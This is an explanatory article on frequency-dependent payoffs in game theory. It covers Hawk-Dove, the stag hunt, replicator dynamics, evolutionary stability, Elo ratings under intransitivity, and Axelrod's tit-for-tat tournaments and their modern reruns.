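# Frequency dependence: why the best strategy depends on what others are playing

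## How a strategy's payoff depends on what others are playing

Frequency dependence means that a strategy's payoff changes with how common it and the other strategies are among the players. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where payoff means reproductive success. Biologists borrowed most of the mathematics from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

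The best-known example predates the mathematical theory. In 1930 the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher wanted to explain why so many mammals produce about as many sons as daughters, even in species like the northern elephant seal, where most males never mate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), Fisher's answer was that the value of a son depends on how many other sons there are. If females outnumber males, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. If males outnumber females, parents who produce daughters have more. The advantage disappears only when the numbers are equal, so the population settles there.

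So whether sons are better than daughters depends on what everyone else is producing. In *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, Riechert and Hammerstein (1983) make the general point that looking for the single best trait works only if an individual's success is independent of what the others do. Otherwise the best trait changes whenever the frequencies change. Sigmund and Hilbe (2015), in *Game Theory*, give the example of trees, which put a lot of their resources into height because the neighbouring trees do. The scores of programs in a tournament, or of language models on a leaderboard that compares them in pairs, also depend on the other entrants.

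### Payoff against a mix

A strategy is a rule that determines what a player does in every situation the game can produce. It need not be a conscious plan. A chess program is a strategy, and so is an inherited habit of backing down from fights.

To compare strategies, write down what each one earns against each of the others. The resulting table is the payoff matrix, $A$. The entry $a_{ij}$, in row $i$ and column $j$, is the payoff to strategy $i$ when it meets strategy $j$. Next, write $x_j$ for the population share of strategy $j$, the fraction of players who use it. If opponents turn up at random, a player of strategy $i$ meets strategy $j$ with probability $x_j$, and so earns on average

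$$(Ax)_i = a_{i1}x_1 + a_{i2}x_2 + \dots + a_{in}x_n .$$

Each payoff in the row is weighted by how often the strategy meets that opponent. The opponents and their weights make up the field. If the weights change, $(Ax)_i$ changes too, even though the matrix stays the same.

A strategy's average score in a round robin, the tournament in which every entrant meets every other, is the same sum with weights set by the entry list. With ten entrants, each also playing a copy of itself, every $x_j$ is one tenth. If two people submit the same program, its weight doubles, and the programs that do well against it move up. A tournament table therefore ranks the entrants at one particular mix, which may not resemble the mix they meet afterwards.

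### Three small games

In the Hawk–Dove game, two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is hurt or its opponent leaves. A Dove only displays, and leaves as soon as its opponent attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the fight, for a payoff of 2, or losing it, for a payoff of −4, so its average payoff is −1. Two Doves share the prize.

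| Payoff to the row player | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a share $p$ of the population plays Hawk. On average, a Hawk then earns $-1 \cdot p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 3p$, and a Dove earns $0 \cdot p + 1(1-p) = 1 - p$. When 10% are Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.7 and a Dove earns 0.9. When 90% are Hawks, a Hawk earns −0.7 and a Dove earns 0.1. The two strategies earn the same when the share of Hawks is 50%, which equals the value of the prize divided by the cost of the fight.

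This is negative frequency dependence, in which a strategy does worse relative to its rivals as it spreads. A Dove's payoff rises as Doves spread, but a Hawk's rises three times as fast, so Doves do worse relative to Hawks. At the tie, both types earn 0.5, less than the 1 that Doves earn in a population of all Doves.

Whether strategies play copies of themselves can decide the outcome of a Hawk-Dove tournament. If one Hawk and one Dove enter and each also plays a copy of itself, both average 0.5. Without the games against copies, Hawk wins 2 to 0.

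In the stag hunt, by contrast, frequency dependence is positive, because hunting stag earns more the more people do it. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns payoffs to Rousseau's story. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3 regardless. If a share $s$ of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns $4s$ on average, which exceeds 3 only when $s$ is above 75%. Stag hunting therefore takes over if its share starts above 75%, and hare hunting takes over if it starts below. A round robin that weighted the two strategies equally would rank hare first, by 3 to 2, although a population of stag hunters is better off than a population of hare hunters.

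All of this assumes that players meet at random. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle also let the hunters learn whom to hunt with, by returning more often to partners with whom they had done well. Stag hunters then found each other and prospered, even when they started as a minority. The $x$ in the formula is no longer the same for stag hunters and hare hunters.

In rock–paper–scissors, no strategy leads in the long run. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, rock earns on average the share of scissors in the population minus the share of paper, and the other two payoffs work the same way. In a population of 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, paper earns 0.4, rock 0 and scissors −0.4. Once paper has taken over, scissors is the best choice. This pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is called a cycle, and no ranking of the strategies fits all the results. In a tournament with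 one entrant of each kind, all three tie at zero, and adding a second rock puts paper on top. Cycles also occur among male lizards and in cultures of gut bacteria.

### What happens when success breeds copies

So far the shares have stood still. Selection is any process in which strategies that score above average become more common, and the standard model of it is the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - \bar a\right], \qquad \bar a = x_1(Ax)_1 + \dots + x_n(Ax)_n .$$

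Here $\bar a$ is the average payoff across the population. The proportional growth rate of a strategy's share equals its payoff minus the average, so strategies with above-average payoffs spread and those with below-average payoffs shrink.

The equation doesn't require genes. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, show that it also follows if players occasionally look at another player and copy them with a probability proportional to how much better that player is doing. It does require a large population and random meetings. A strategy whose share is zero stays at zero, so selection can only spread strategies that are already present.

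With just two strategies the equation simplifies, because all that matters is which one earns more:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\left[(Ax)_1 - (Ax)_2\right].$$

For Hawk–Dove the bracket is $1 - 2p$. Hawks increase when they are below half of the population and decrease when they are above it, so any mixed population ends up half hawks and half doves. For the stag hunt the bracket is $4s - 3$, and the population moves away from 75% stag hunters, up to all stag or down to all hare. Skyrms concludes that a society of hare hunters can't change under this dynamic, even if it would like to, because a few pioneers who hunt stag earn less than everyone around them and disappear. Small random shocks let the population jump between the two states, but it then spends almost all its time hunting hare.

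Rock–paper–scissors has three strategies, so it needs the full equation. Paper always beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so each strategy gives way to the one that beats it, but the sizes of the payoffs determine whether this cycle dies out. If wins and losses are equal in size, the strategies' shares of the population follow closed loops forever. If losses are larger, the loops widen until nearly the whole population plays one strategy, then nearly all of it plays the next. If wins are larger, the loops shrink towards a share of one third for each strategy.

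### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Game theorists usually look for states where players could stop changing strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may use mixed strategies, choosing at random with set probabilities. In Hawk–Dove, playing Hawk half the time is an equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. The stag hunt has three equilibria: everyone hunts stag, everyone hunts hare, or 75% hunt stag, though this last one is unstable.

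At the last equilibrium, 75%, nobody gains by switching, yet any small change in the shares sends the population to one end, where everyone plays the same strategy. In rock–paper–scissors with equal stakes, the shares circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it. Hofbauer and Sigmund prove that any stable resting point of the replicator equation is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is stable, so a Nash equilibrium can be a poor forecast of where a population goes.

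In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tried to explain why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know whether it could be good for the individual snake, so they asked which way of fighting, once common, would prevent any alternative from spreading.

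Write $E(I,J)$ for the payoff to strategy $I$ against strategy $J$. Then $I$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy $J$, one of these holds:

- $E(I,I) > E(J,I)$, or
- $E(I,I) = E(J,I)$ and $E(I,J) > E(J,J)$.

A rare newcomer plays almost entirely against the established strategy $I$. If it does worse against $I$ than $I$ does against itself, which is the strict inequality, it dies out. If it does equally well, selection at first neither favors nor opposes it, and it can become more common by chance. Newcomers then start to meet one another, and $I$ can resist them only if it does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. If those payoffs are also equal, the newcomer is a neutral mutant and can keep spreading by chance.

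The half-and-half mix in Hawk–Dove is evolutionarily stable. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, so the tie-break is whether the mix earns more against a rival than the rival earns against itself. The mix earns −0.5 against a pure Hawk, which earns −1 against itself, and 1.5 against a pure Dove, which earns 1 against itself. In rock–paper–scissors with equal stakes, the one-third mix fails this test because it scores zero against rock, and so does rock. That game has no evolutionarily stable strategy.

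Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between five fighting strategies, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100. Mouse never attacks and runs from any attack. Hawk always attacks. Bully attacks but backs down from an opponent who hits back. Retaliator fights by harmless conventions unless attacked, and Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally tries an attack to see how its opponent responds. The paper prints the full payoff matrix, so we can compare each strategy's round-robin score with what it would earn in a population made up almost entirely of Retaliators.

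| Strategy | Average against all five, equally weighted | Payoff among Retaliators |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | 29.9 | 11.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Retaliator | 23.2 | 29.0 |
| Mouse | 22.8 | 29.0 |
| Hawk | 19.6 | −18.1 |

Bully wins the round robin mostly by earning 80 points a contest against Mouse, which is a fifth of the field only because the list has five strategies. But Hawks could invade a population of Bullies, where a Hawk earns 74.6 points a contest and a Bully earns 41.5. Maynard Smith and Price expected selection to leave mainly Retaliators, which are third in the table, or Prober-Retaliators, which are second.

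Which of those two prevails depends on how common Mice are, because probing helps only against an opponent that won't hit back. Prober-Retaliator takes over when Mice exceed 7% of the population. In the last column, Retaliator and Mouse tie at 29.0, and all four pairings of the two give that payoff because neither ever starts a real fight. Maynard Smith and Price counted Retaliator as evolutionarily stable, while remarking that "Mouse does equally well". By the formal definition later in their paper, Retaliator falls just short, and Mouse is a neutral mutant. This matters because Mice can drift upwards among Retaliators with nothing to stop them, and once they pass 7%, Prober-Retaliators can spread.

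### When one strategy does simply win

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more at every possible mix of strategies. In some games, one strategy strictly dominates all its rivals, so it comes first in any tournament and under any starting shares.

The famous example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share $c$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns $3c$ on average and a defector earns $5c + (1-c) = 1 + 4c$. The defector's payoff ranges from 1 to 5 depending on $c$, but it always exceeds the cooperator's by $1 + c$, so defecting is the better strategy whatever others play.

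Under the replicator equation, cooperation therefore dies out from any mixed start. However, Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that under some other plausible copying rules, strictly dominated strategies can survive in certain games. The spread of defection lowers everyone's payoff, including the defectors'. The average falls from near 3, when almost everybody cooperates, to 1, even though defectors earn more than cooperators at every step.

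Defection is dominant when the game is played only once. If the same two players may meet again, a strategy can respond to what the other did last time, and constant defection is no longer always the best choice. Skyrms works through a version with slightly different payoffs and a 60% chance of another round after each one. He compares constant defection with a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects. The result is a stag hunt, in which the conditional cooperators do better than the constant defectors once they make up more than two thirds of the population.

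### One number per player

A payoff matrix gets unwieldy fast, and people who rank chess players or AI models generally want a single figure for each. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo devised it for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Every player $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$, a positive number, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

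$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}} .$$

The right-hand form uses the Elo scale, as in chess, where $R_i$ is $400\log_{10}\pi_i$ plus a constant. Only the difference between two ratings affects the chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives odds of ten to one. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build artifacts that then compete head to head, reports its results on this scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the baseline for ranking language models.

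The Elo system keeps a running estimate of these ratings. After each game, it moves points from the loser to the winner, moving more points when the result was less likely given their ratings.

The formula is correct only if one scale of strength fits every pair. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give the exact condition, which is that odds must multiply along a chain. If Ann beats Bob at two to one and Bob beats Carl at three to one, Ann must beat Carl at six to one. A cycle must therefore be as likely in one direction as in the other. Suppose rock, paper and scissors are players who each win their good match-up 75% of the time. One game per pair then produces the expected cycle 42% of the time and the reverse cycle less than 2% of the time, which no three ratings can reproduce. Ratings have too few free quantities to describe every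 pairing separately. The final round of *ArtifactArena* has 59 champions and 1,711 pairings, but its ratings have only 58 free quantities, which is enough when strength is one-dimensional.

When the true results don't fit a single scale, the ratings depend on the schedule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that there are then always at least two ways of choosing who plays whom that lead to different final ratings. If all pairs of the three players above meet equally often, all three get the same rating, and the forecast for every game is a useless 50%. If rock and paper never meet, rock settles 191 points above scissors, and scissors 191 above paper. Rock is then 382 points above paper and forecast to beat it nine times in ten, but paper actually beats rock three times in four. If paper and scissors never meet instead, paper comes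 first, and if rock and scissors never meet, scissors does.

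## Tit for tat in Axelrod's tournaments

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection is best against some opponents but not against others. A player who doesn't know the opponent therefore needs a strategy that does well on average against possible opponents. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tried to find one by holding two computer tournaments.

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported the first tournament. Fourteen entrants, most of them recruited from people who had published on game theory, each submitted a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself, and against a program that chose moves at random. Each round had the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average points per match. Two programs that always cooperate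 with each other get 600 points each, and two that always defect get 200.

Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, tit for tat. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It was the simplest program in the contest and averaged 504 points. The runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, averaged 500.

### Winning without beating anyone

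Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any match. Suppose it plays 200 rounds against a program that always defects. In the first round, tit for tat cooperates and gets 0 points, while the defector gets 5. In the other 199 rounds, both defect and each gets 1 point per round, so the defector wins 204 to 199.

Tit for tat either draws a match or loses it by 5 points. The difference between the two scores changes only in rounds where one player defects and the other cooperates, and each such round shifts it by 5 points in the defector's favor. Tit for tat repeats each of its opponent's defections one round later, so both players defect equally often unless the opponent defects in the last round, which leaves tit for tat one defection behind.

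Tit for tat can still win a tournament scored by total points, depending on which other programs enter. If the only entrants are tit for tat and a program that always defects, and each also plays a copy of itself, tit for tat scores 600 against its copy and 199 against the defector, for a total of 799. The defector scores 200 against its copy and 204 against tit for tat, for a total of 404. If a program that always cooperates joins, tit for tat gains 600 points from it and the defector gains 1,000. The defector now leads by 1,404 to 1,399, although the scores in its match with tit for tat have not changed.

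The first tournament had no program that was so easy to exploit. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) attributes the result mainly to what he calls niceness, which means not defecting first before the last couple of rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with average scores from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

The nice programs scored about 600 points against one another, so their order depended on the other seven opponents, and most of all on a program called Downing. Downing estimated how often its opponent cooperated after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected, then chose the move it expected to score more. It started by assuming that its opponent wasn't responding to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies led it to cooperate, and tit for tat scored 597 points in the match. The program that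 finished sixth scored only 200 against Downing. Averaged over 15 opponents, that difference is about 26 points, almost exactly tit for tat's lead over that program.

Axelrod also found three programs that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample submission, and it would have averaged 532. Another was Downing with a more optimistic opening assumption, which would have averaged 542.

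### The second tournament

Axelrod sent his analysis of the first tournament to everyone who wanted to enter the second, and reported the second tournament's results in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). It had 62 entries, most of them from computer hobbyists, plus a random program. Axelrod did not announce the length of the matches, to stop programs from defecting just before the end. Each pair played five matches, of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds.

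Anyone could have submitted tit for tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again. It averaged 434.73 points, narrowly ahead of Danny Champion's program, which averaged 433.88. Mutual cooperation throughout would have earned 453.

John Maynard Smith, the biologist who had helped to define the evolutionarily stable strategy, entered tit for two tats in the second tournament, and it finished 24th. It would have won the first tournament, but it did poorly in this one because some entrants had read that forgiving programs did well and had written programs to exploit them. One of these, Tester, defects in the first round. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates and then plays tit for tat for the rest of the game. If not, it soon starts defecting every other round. Tester never defects twice in a row against tit for two tats, which therefore cooperates throughout and loses badly.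 Tester itself finished only 46th.

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from the two tournaments: don't envy the other player's score, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. Nice programs, meaning those that were never the first to defect, did well again in the second tournament, making up fourteen of the top fifteen and only one of the bottom fifteen.

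Axelrod tested whether the result depended on who had entered. He found that programs' scores against just five of the entries accounted for 96% of the variation in their overall scores. He treated each of the five as representing a group of similar opponents, and calculated the results of five hypothetical tournaments, each with a different group made five times as large. In a sixth, he enlarged the part of the scores that the five entries didn't explain. Tit for tat won five of the six and came second in the other, behind a program that had finished 49th in the actual tournament.

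This is good evidence that tit for tat's win didn't depend on the exact proportions of programs in the field. But these tests only changed the weights of programs that people had already entered, as did Axelrod's simulation, in which each program's score decided how common it would be in the next generation. Those people had all read that tit for tat had won the first tournament. Axelrod suggested that part of its success might come from entrants expecting it to be there and designing their programs to do well with it.

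### Changing the rules of the contest

Opponents are only one of the things that an organiser chooses. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, took the scores from the first tournament and asked whether tit for tat would still have won under other rules. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit for tat.)

They first varied the format, splitting the 15 programs into three groups of five, letting each group play a round robin, and sending the three winners to a final. They tried all 756,756 ways to make the groups. Tit for tat reached the final in 42.1% of cases, more often than any other program, but won the tournament in only 11.0%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and the program that had finished sixth in Axelrod's table won 24.8%.

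The reason is the last two rounds. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program got 600 points against tit for tat, which got 595. Those are exactly the scores that result if one side defects in rounds 199 and 200 after 198 rounds of cooperation, since the defector gets 594 + 5 + 1 and tit for tat gets 594 + 0 + 1. In a final between three cooperative programs, a few points like these decide the winner. But defecting at the end works only if the players know when the match will end, and in Axelrod's second tournament they didn't. The format result is therefore weaker evidence against tit for tat in general than it looks. It does support niceness, since the eight nice programs together won 99.7% of these tournaments.

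Next, Rapoport and colleagues counted matches won instead of points, as many sports do. Tit for tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most wins had come eleventh on points. Across all 15 programs, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. In a tournament of 223 programs from 2004, it was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

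In larger tournaments, too, the strategies that win the most matches are not the ones that score the most points. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran 176 strategies against one another 50,000 times. Constant defection was among the top fifteen match-winners, beating about 162 of its 175 opponents in a typical run, but none of those fifteen was among the top fifteen on points. Tit for tat never won a match, and it never won any of these tournaments either.

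Whether this counts against Axelrod depends on what one wants to know. He had already answered the objection in his book, where he wrote that if players care only about beating the opponent, the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. One player's gain is then the other's loss, and constant defection is the dominant strategy. Ranking by matches won measures success at that other game, though many entrants seem to have been playing it. Rapoport and colleagues judged from the program descriptions that most entries had been designed to win individual encounters.

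The objection about payoffs is the least developed of the three. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as the four payoffs come in the right order and players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Rapoport and colleagues gave an example in which each player earns 1 for mutual cooperation and loses 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 50 and the cooperator loses 50. One unanswered defection then leaves tit for tat 51 points worse off, about a quarter of what it can earn by cooperating for 200 rounds. They suspected that tit for tat might not win with even more extreme payoffs, but they didn't run that tournament. They relied mainly on simulations by Tobias Kretz, in which different payoffs produced different winners.

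### Running the 1980 programs again

For decades nobody could check either tournament by rerunning it. Axelrod told the mathematician Vincent Knight by email that he no longer had the programs from the first one. The Fortran code for the 62 entries to the second survived on a University of Michigan web page, but the program that ran the tournament did not.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original code working with as few changes as they could. They connected it to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which ran and scored the matches. The original functions still chose every move, so the team did not have to guess what an entrant had meant. Some of the programs make random choices, and nobody knows which random numbers Axelrod's computer used, so the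 team ran the tournament 25,000 times.

Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31%, and seven other programs shared the rest. Across all the runs, tit for tat averaged 2.878 points per round and Borufsen's program 2.861. Axelrod ran his tournament once, and with other random numbers a different program would have won more than a third of the time.

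Most of the other programs finished close to their original places. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, usually by one to three places, and Roger Hotz's program came last again. The main surprise was Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Its code didn't reset a counter between matches. The team corrected this before running the program, but couldn't tell whether the error had affected the 1980 result.

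Borufsen's program is a more elaborate version of tit for tat. It usually copies the opponent's previous move, but it has ways to escape long runs of mutual defection or alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent looks random or very uncooperative, and if so, it starts defecting. It had little use for these devices in the 1980 tournament, because the programs cooperated in 75% of all rounds.

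### Adding opponents

Axelrod-Python contains 209 strategies that were not in the 1980 tournament. Knight and colleagues examined what would have happened if one to four of them had also entered, covering every possible combination, or nearly 79 million tournaments.

| Newcomers | Possible tournaments | Tit for tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
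| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

With one newcomer, tit for tat wins 177 of the 209 tournaments (85%), Borufsen's program wins 31, and another 1980 entry wins one. The 85% and the 63% measure different things, so they don't show that a newcomer improves tit for tat's chances. The 63% is its share of wins when one field is rerun with fresh random numbers, while the 85% is its share across different newcomers, using scores from matches that the team repeated 250 times to remove most of the luck. Knight and colleagues don't explain the rise from three newcomers to four.

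A few newcomers change little because each program's score is averaged over many opponents. Tit for tat leads Borufsen's program by 0.017 points per round, averaged over 63 opponents. To cancel that lead, a single newcomer has to give Borufsen's program about 1.1 points per round more than it gives tit for tat, a large difference when steady cooperation earns 3. Four newcomers have to give it about 0.27 more on average. If all 209 enter, an average difference of 0.005 is enough.

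Knight and colleagues ran that tournament too, with all 272 strategies. Borufsen's program did best among the 1980 entries and came 16th. Tit for tat came 57th, still in the top quarter, and Champion's program came 85th.

They also ran tournaments with noise, a small chance that a move comes out as its opposite. Tit for tat handles errors badly, and Axelrod had already described why in his account of its match against Joss in the first tournament. Joss is a version of tit for tat that defects one time in ten after the other player cooperates. Joss defected in round 6, tit for tat retaliated in round 7, Joss retaliated in round 8, and the two kept taking turns defecting. Joss made another unprovoked defection in round 25, and from then on both defected in every round. The match ended 241 to 236, whereas steady cooperation would have given each player 600. With noise, two copies of tit for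 tat can fall into the same pattern by accident.

The table shows where tit for tat finished in each of the larger or noisier tournaments, next to the best-placed of the 1980 entries.

| Field | Tit for tat | Best 1980 entry |
|---|---|---|
| The 63 programs of 1980 | 1st | tit for tat |
| The same, plus the entrants of a 2012 tournament | 4th | Borufsen's, 2nd |
| The 63 programs, 1% noise | 28th | Mark Batell's, 1st |
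| All 272 strategies | 57th | Borufsen's, 16th |
| All 272, 1% noise | 70th | Mark Batell's, 5th |
| All 272, 5% noise | 69th | Robyn Dawes and Mark Batell's, 3rd |

The 2012 tournament included zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed relation between the two players' scores, and a generous one came first in the enlarged field. In 1980, Batell's program had finished 47th and the one he wrote with Dawes 36th. The original rules didn't include noise, though, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants would probably have planned for errors if they had.

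Tit for tat does very well in fields similar to the 1980 one and is mediocre in very different ones, and both results come from the same matches. In 1980 most opponents would cooperate with a program that cooperated and retaliated promptly, because many entrants had tit for tat in mind when they wrote their programs. Adding a few programs or reweighting the old ones leaves that majority in place. In the tournament of 272, the 1980 programs make up less than a quarter of the field, and the average rate of cooperation falls from 75% to 63%. The larger field also has more opponents that a program can profitably exploit, and tit for tat doesn't exploit any of them. Knight (2025) writes in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

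The same caution applies to the programs that replaced tit for tat at the top. A computer had tuned eleven of the first fifteen in the tournament of 272 by trial and error. Harper and colleagues produced most of these by keeping the versions that scored best against opponents from the same library and then varying them, so the strategies later faced many of the opponents they had trained on. The winner picks its move from a table, based on the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two moves. The opponent's opening moves presumably help it identify the kind of program it is facing, which is most useful when the programs are familiar.

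### Which of Axelrod's lessons hold in other fields

A more direct way to test general advice is to vary the field repeatedly and see which traits keep appearing near the top. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, did this with 195 strategies from the library. In each of about 11,400 trials, they drew a random number of strategies, from 3 to 195, and a random match length of up to 200 rounds. They then ran four tournaments with that field. One was standard, one had noise, one gave each round some chance of being the last, and one had both noise and random endings. For the last three kinds, they concentrated on tournaments with noise and stopping rates of at most 10%. This left 1,150 noisy tournaments, 1,134 with random endings and only 117 with both, so the results for that last group are the least certain.

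No strategy did best in every kind of tournament. One of the trained strategies had the best typical rank in standard tournaments. In noisy tournaments, the strategy with the best typical rank was DBS, which models its opponent's behavior and plays accordingly. It won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered.

Two of Axelrod's four pieces of advice still hold, with qualifications. Not being the first to defect still works if there is no noise or if matches are long. Reciprocity also still works, but the right amount of forgiveness depends on the setting. A strategy should retaliate quickly in short matches and forgive some defections in noisy ones. Axelrod had similarly concluded that the best level of forgiveness depends on the environment when tit for two tats fell to 24th place.

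Axelrod's other two recommendations, against envy and cleverness, did not hold up. The best strategies were a little envious, meaning they were willing to come out ahead of some opponents, and many were complicated. Axelrod's warning against cleverness fitted the programs people wrote in 1980, which often misread their opponents. The trained strategies could correct such mistakes over thousands of practice matches.

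Glynatsi and colleagues added a fifth trait to these, adapting to the environment. In their data, strategies did best when they cooperated about as often as the field did on average. The winners in Knight and colleagues' tournaments fit this pattern only loosely. Tit for tat cooperated in 92% of rounds when it won in a field that averaged 75%, and the winner among the 272 strategies cooperated in 76% when the average was 63%. With 1% noise among the 1980 programs, the winner cooperated slightly less than the average, 61% against 65%. The advice is also hard to follow, because these programs keep no information from one match to the next. They can't measure the field's average, so whoever writes or trains one has to guess it beforehand.

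## Tit for tat when successful strategies multiply

In a round robin, the worst program counts for as much as the best. Axelrod thought that people would be unlikely to submit the worst programs again, so he simulated what would happen if each program's share of the field followed its score. Axelrod gave every program from the second tournament the same share at the start and computed the shares for the next generation with the rule

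$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{(Ax)_i}{\bar a},$$

where the symbols are those of the replicator equation. The rule is that equation in steps, and it can't bring in a program that nobody submitted either, so Axelrod called the simulation ecological rather than evolutionary.

The entrants had averaged about 393 points a match and tit for tat had averaged 435, so it grew by about 11% in the first generation. The eleven lowest-scoring programs had all scored 344 or less and shrank by at least 12% a generation. By the fifth generation they were half their original size. By the fiftieth, the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared and most of the middle third was shrinking. Tit for tat kept its lead throughout, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program.

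### The rise and fall of Harrington's program

Paul Harrington's program came eighth in the second tournament and was the only one of the top fifteen that wasn't nice. It is a variant of tit for tat that defects without provocation on move 37 and then at random, more and more often. If the other player ever retaliates straight after one of these defections, the random defections stop.

Harrington's program loses a little against an opponent that retaliates. It got about 452 points against the nice program that finished sixth, one less than steady cooperation would have earned. It does well against a forgiving opponent such as tit for two tats, scoring between 500 and 600 points in their match while tit for two tats scored between 300 and 400.

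For about 200 generations, Harrington's program grew alongside tit for tat. By then, the programs that Harrington's could exploit were dying out. The remaining programs were mostly nice ones, which scored 453 points with one another, while Harrington's program scored less than that against tit for tat and its own copies. Even a one-point shortfall, about 0.2%, compounds over hundreds of generations. Harrington's program was extinct by generation 1,000 because the mix of opponents had changed, while its code and its score in each pairing had stayed the same.

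Axelrod calculated all this from the scores of one tournament. When Knight and colleagues reran that tournament, Harrington's program came fifth on average and won 2.3% of the runs, so it might have started better with other random numbers. It would probably still have failed, because its defection on move 37 is not random.

Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argues that cooperation did well in the simulation because of the limited set of strategies, which leaves open whether it would do well in general. Suppose everyone plays tit for tat for a known 200 rounds. A player who does the same but defects in the last round gets 602 points instead of 600. Once everyone does that, a player scores more by also defecting in round 199, and so on back to the first round. Axelrod ruled this out in the second tournament by keeping the match lengths secret. In Nachbar's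 own simulations of a game with a fixed length, cooperation eventually disappeared, though partial cooperation could last a long time.

Once only nice programs are left, every match ends 453 to 453, so all the programs earn the same and their shares stop changing. Selection can then no longer increase tit for tat's share, and any further change depends on new programs entering.

### How common a strategy has to be

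Suppose that everyone plays matches of 200 rounds with the usual payoffs, and that no strategy counts the rounds. As in the earlier example, tit for tat gets 600 points against its copy and 199 against a constant defector, which gets 204 from tit for tat and 200 from its own copy. If a share $x$ of the population plays tit for tat and the rest always defect, tit for tat earns more when

$$600x + 199(1-x) > 204x + 200(1-x), \quad\text{or}\quad x > \tfrac{1}{397}.$$

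Tit for tat has a tipping point, as in the stag hunt, but at a quarter of one percent of players instead of 75%. For matches of $n$ rounds the threshold is $1/(2n-3)$, so shorter matches make it harder for tit for tat to get started. With ten rounds on average it needs one player in 17, the figure Axelrod gives. It can start from fewer if its players meet one another more often than they would by chance.

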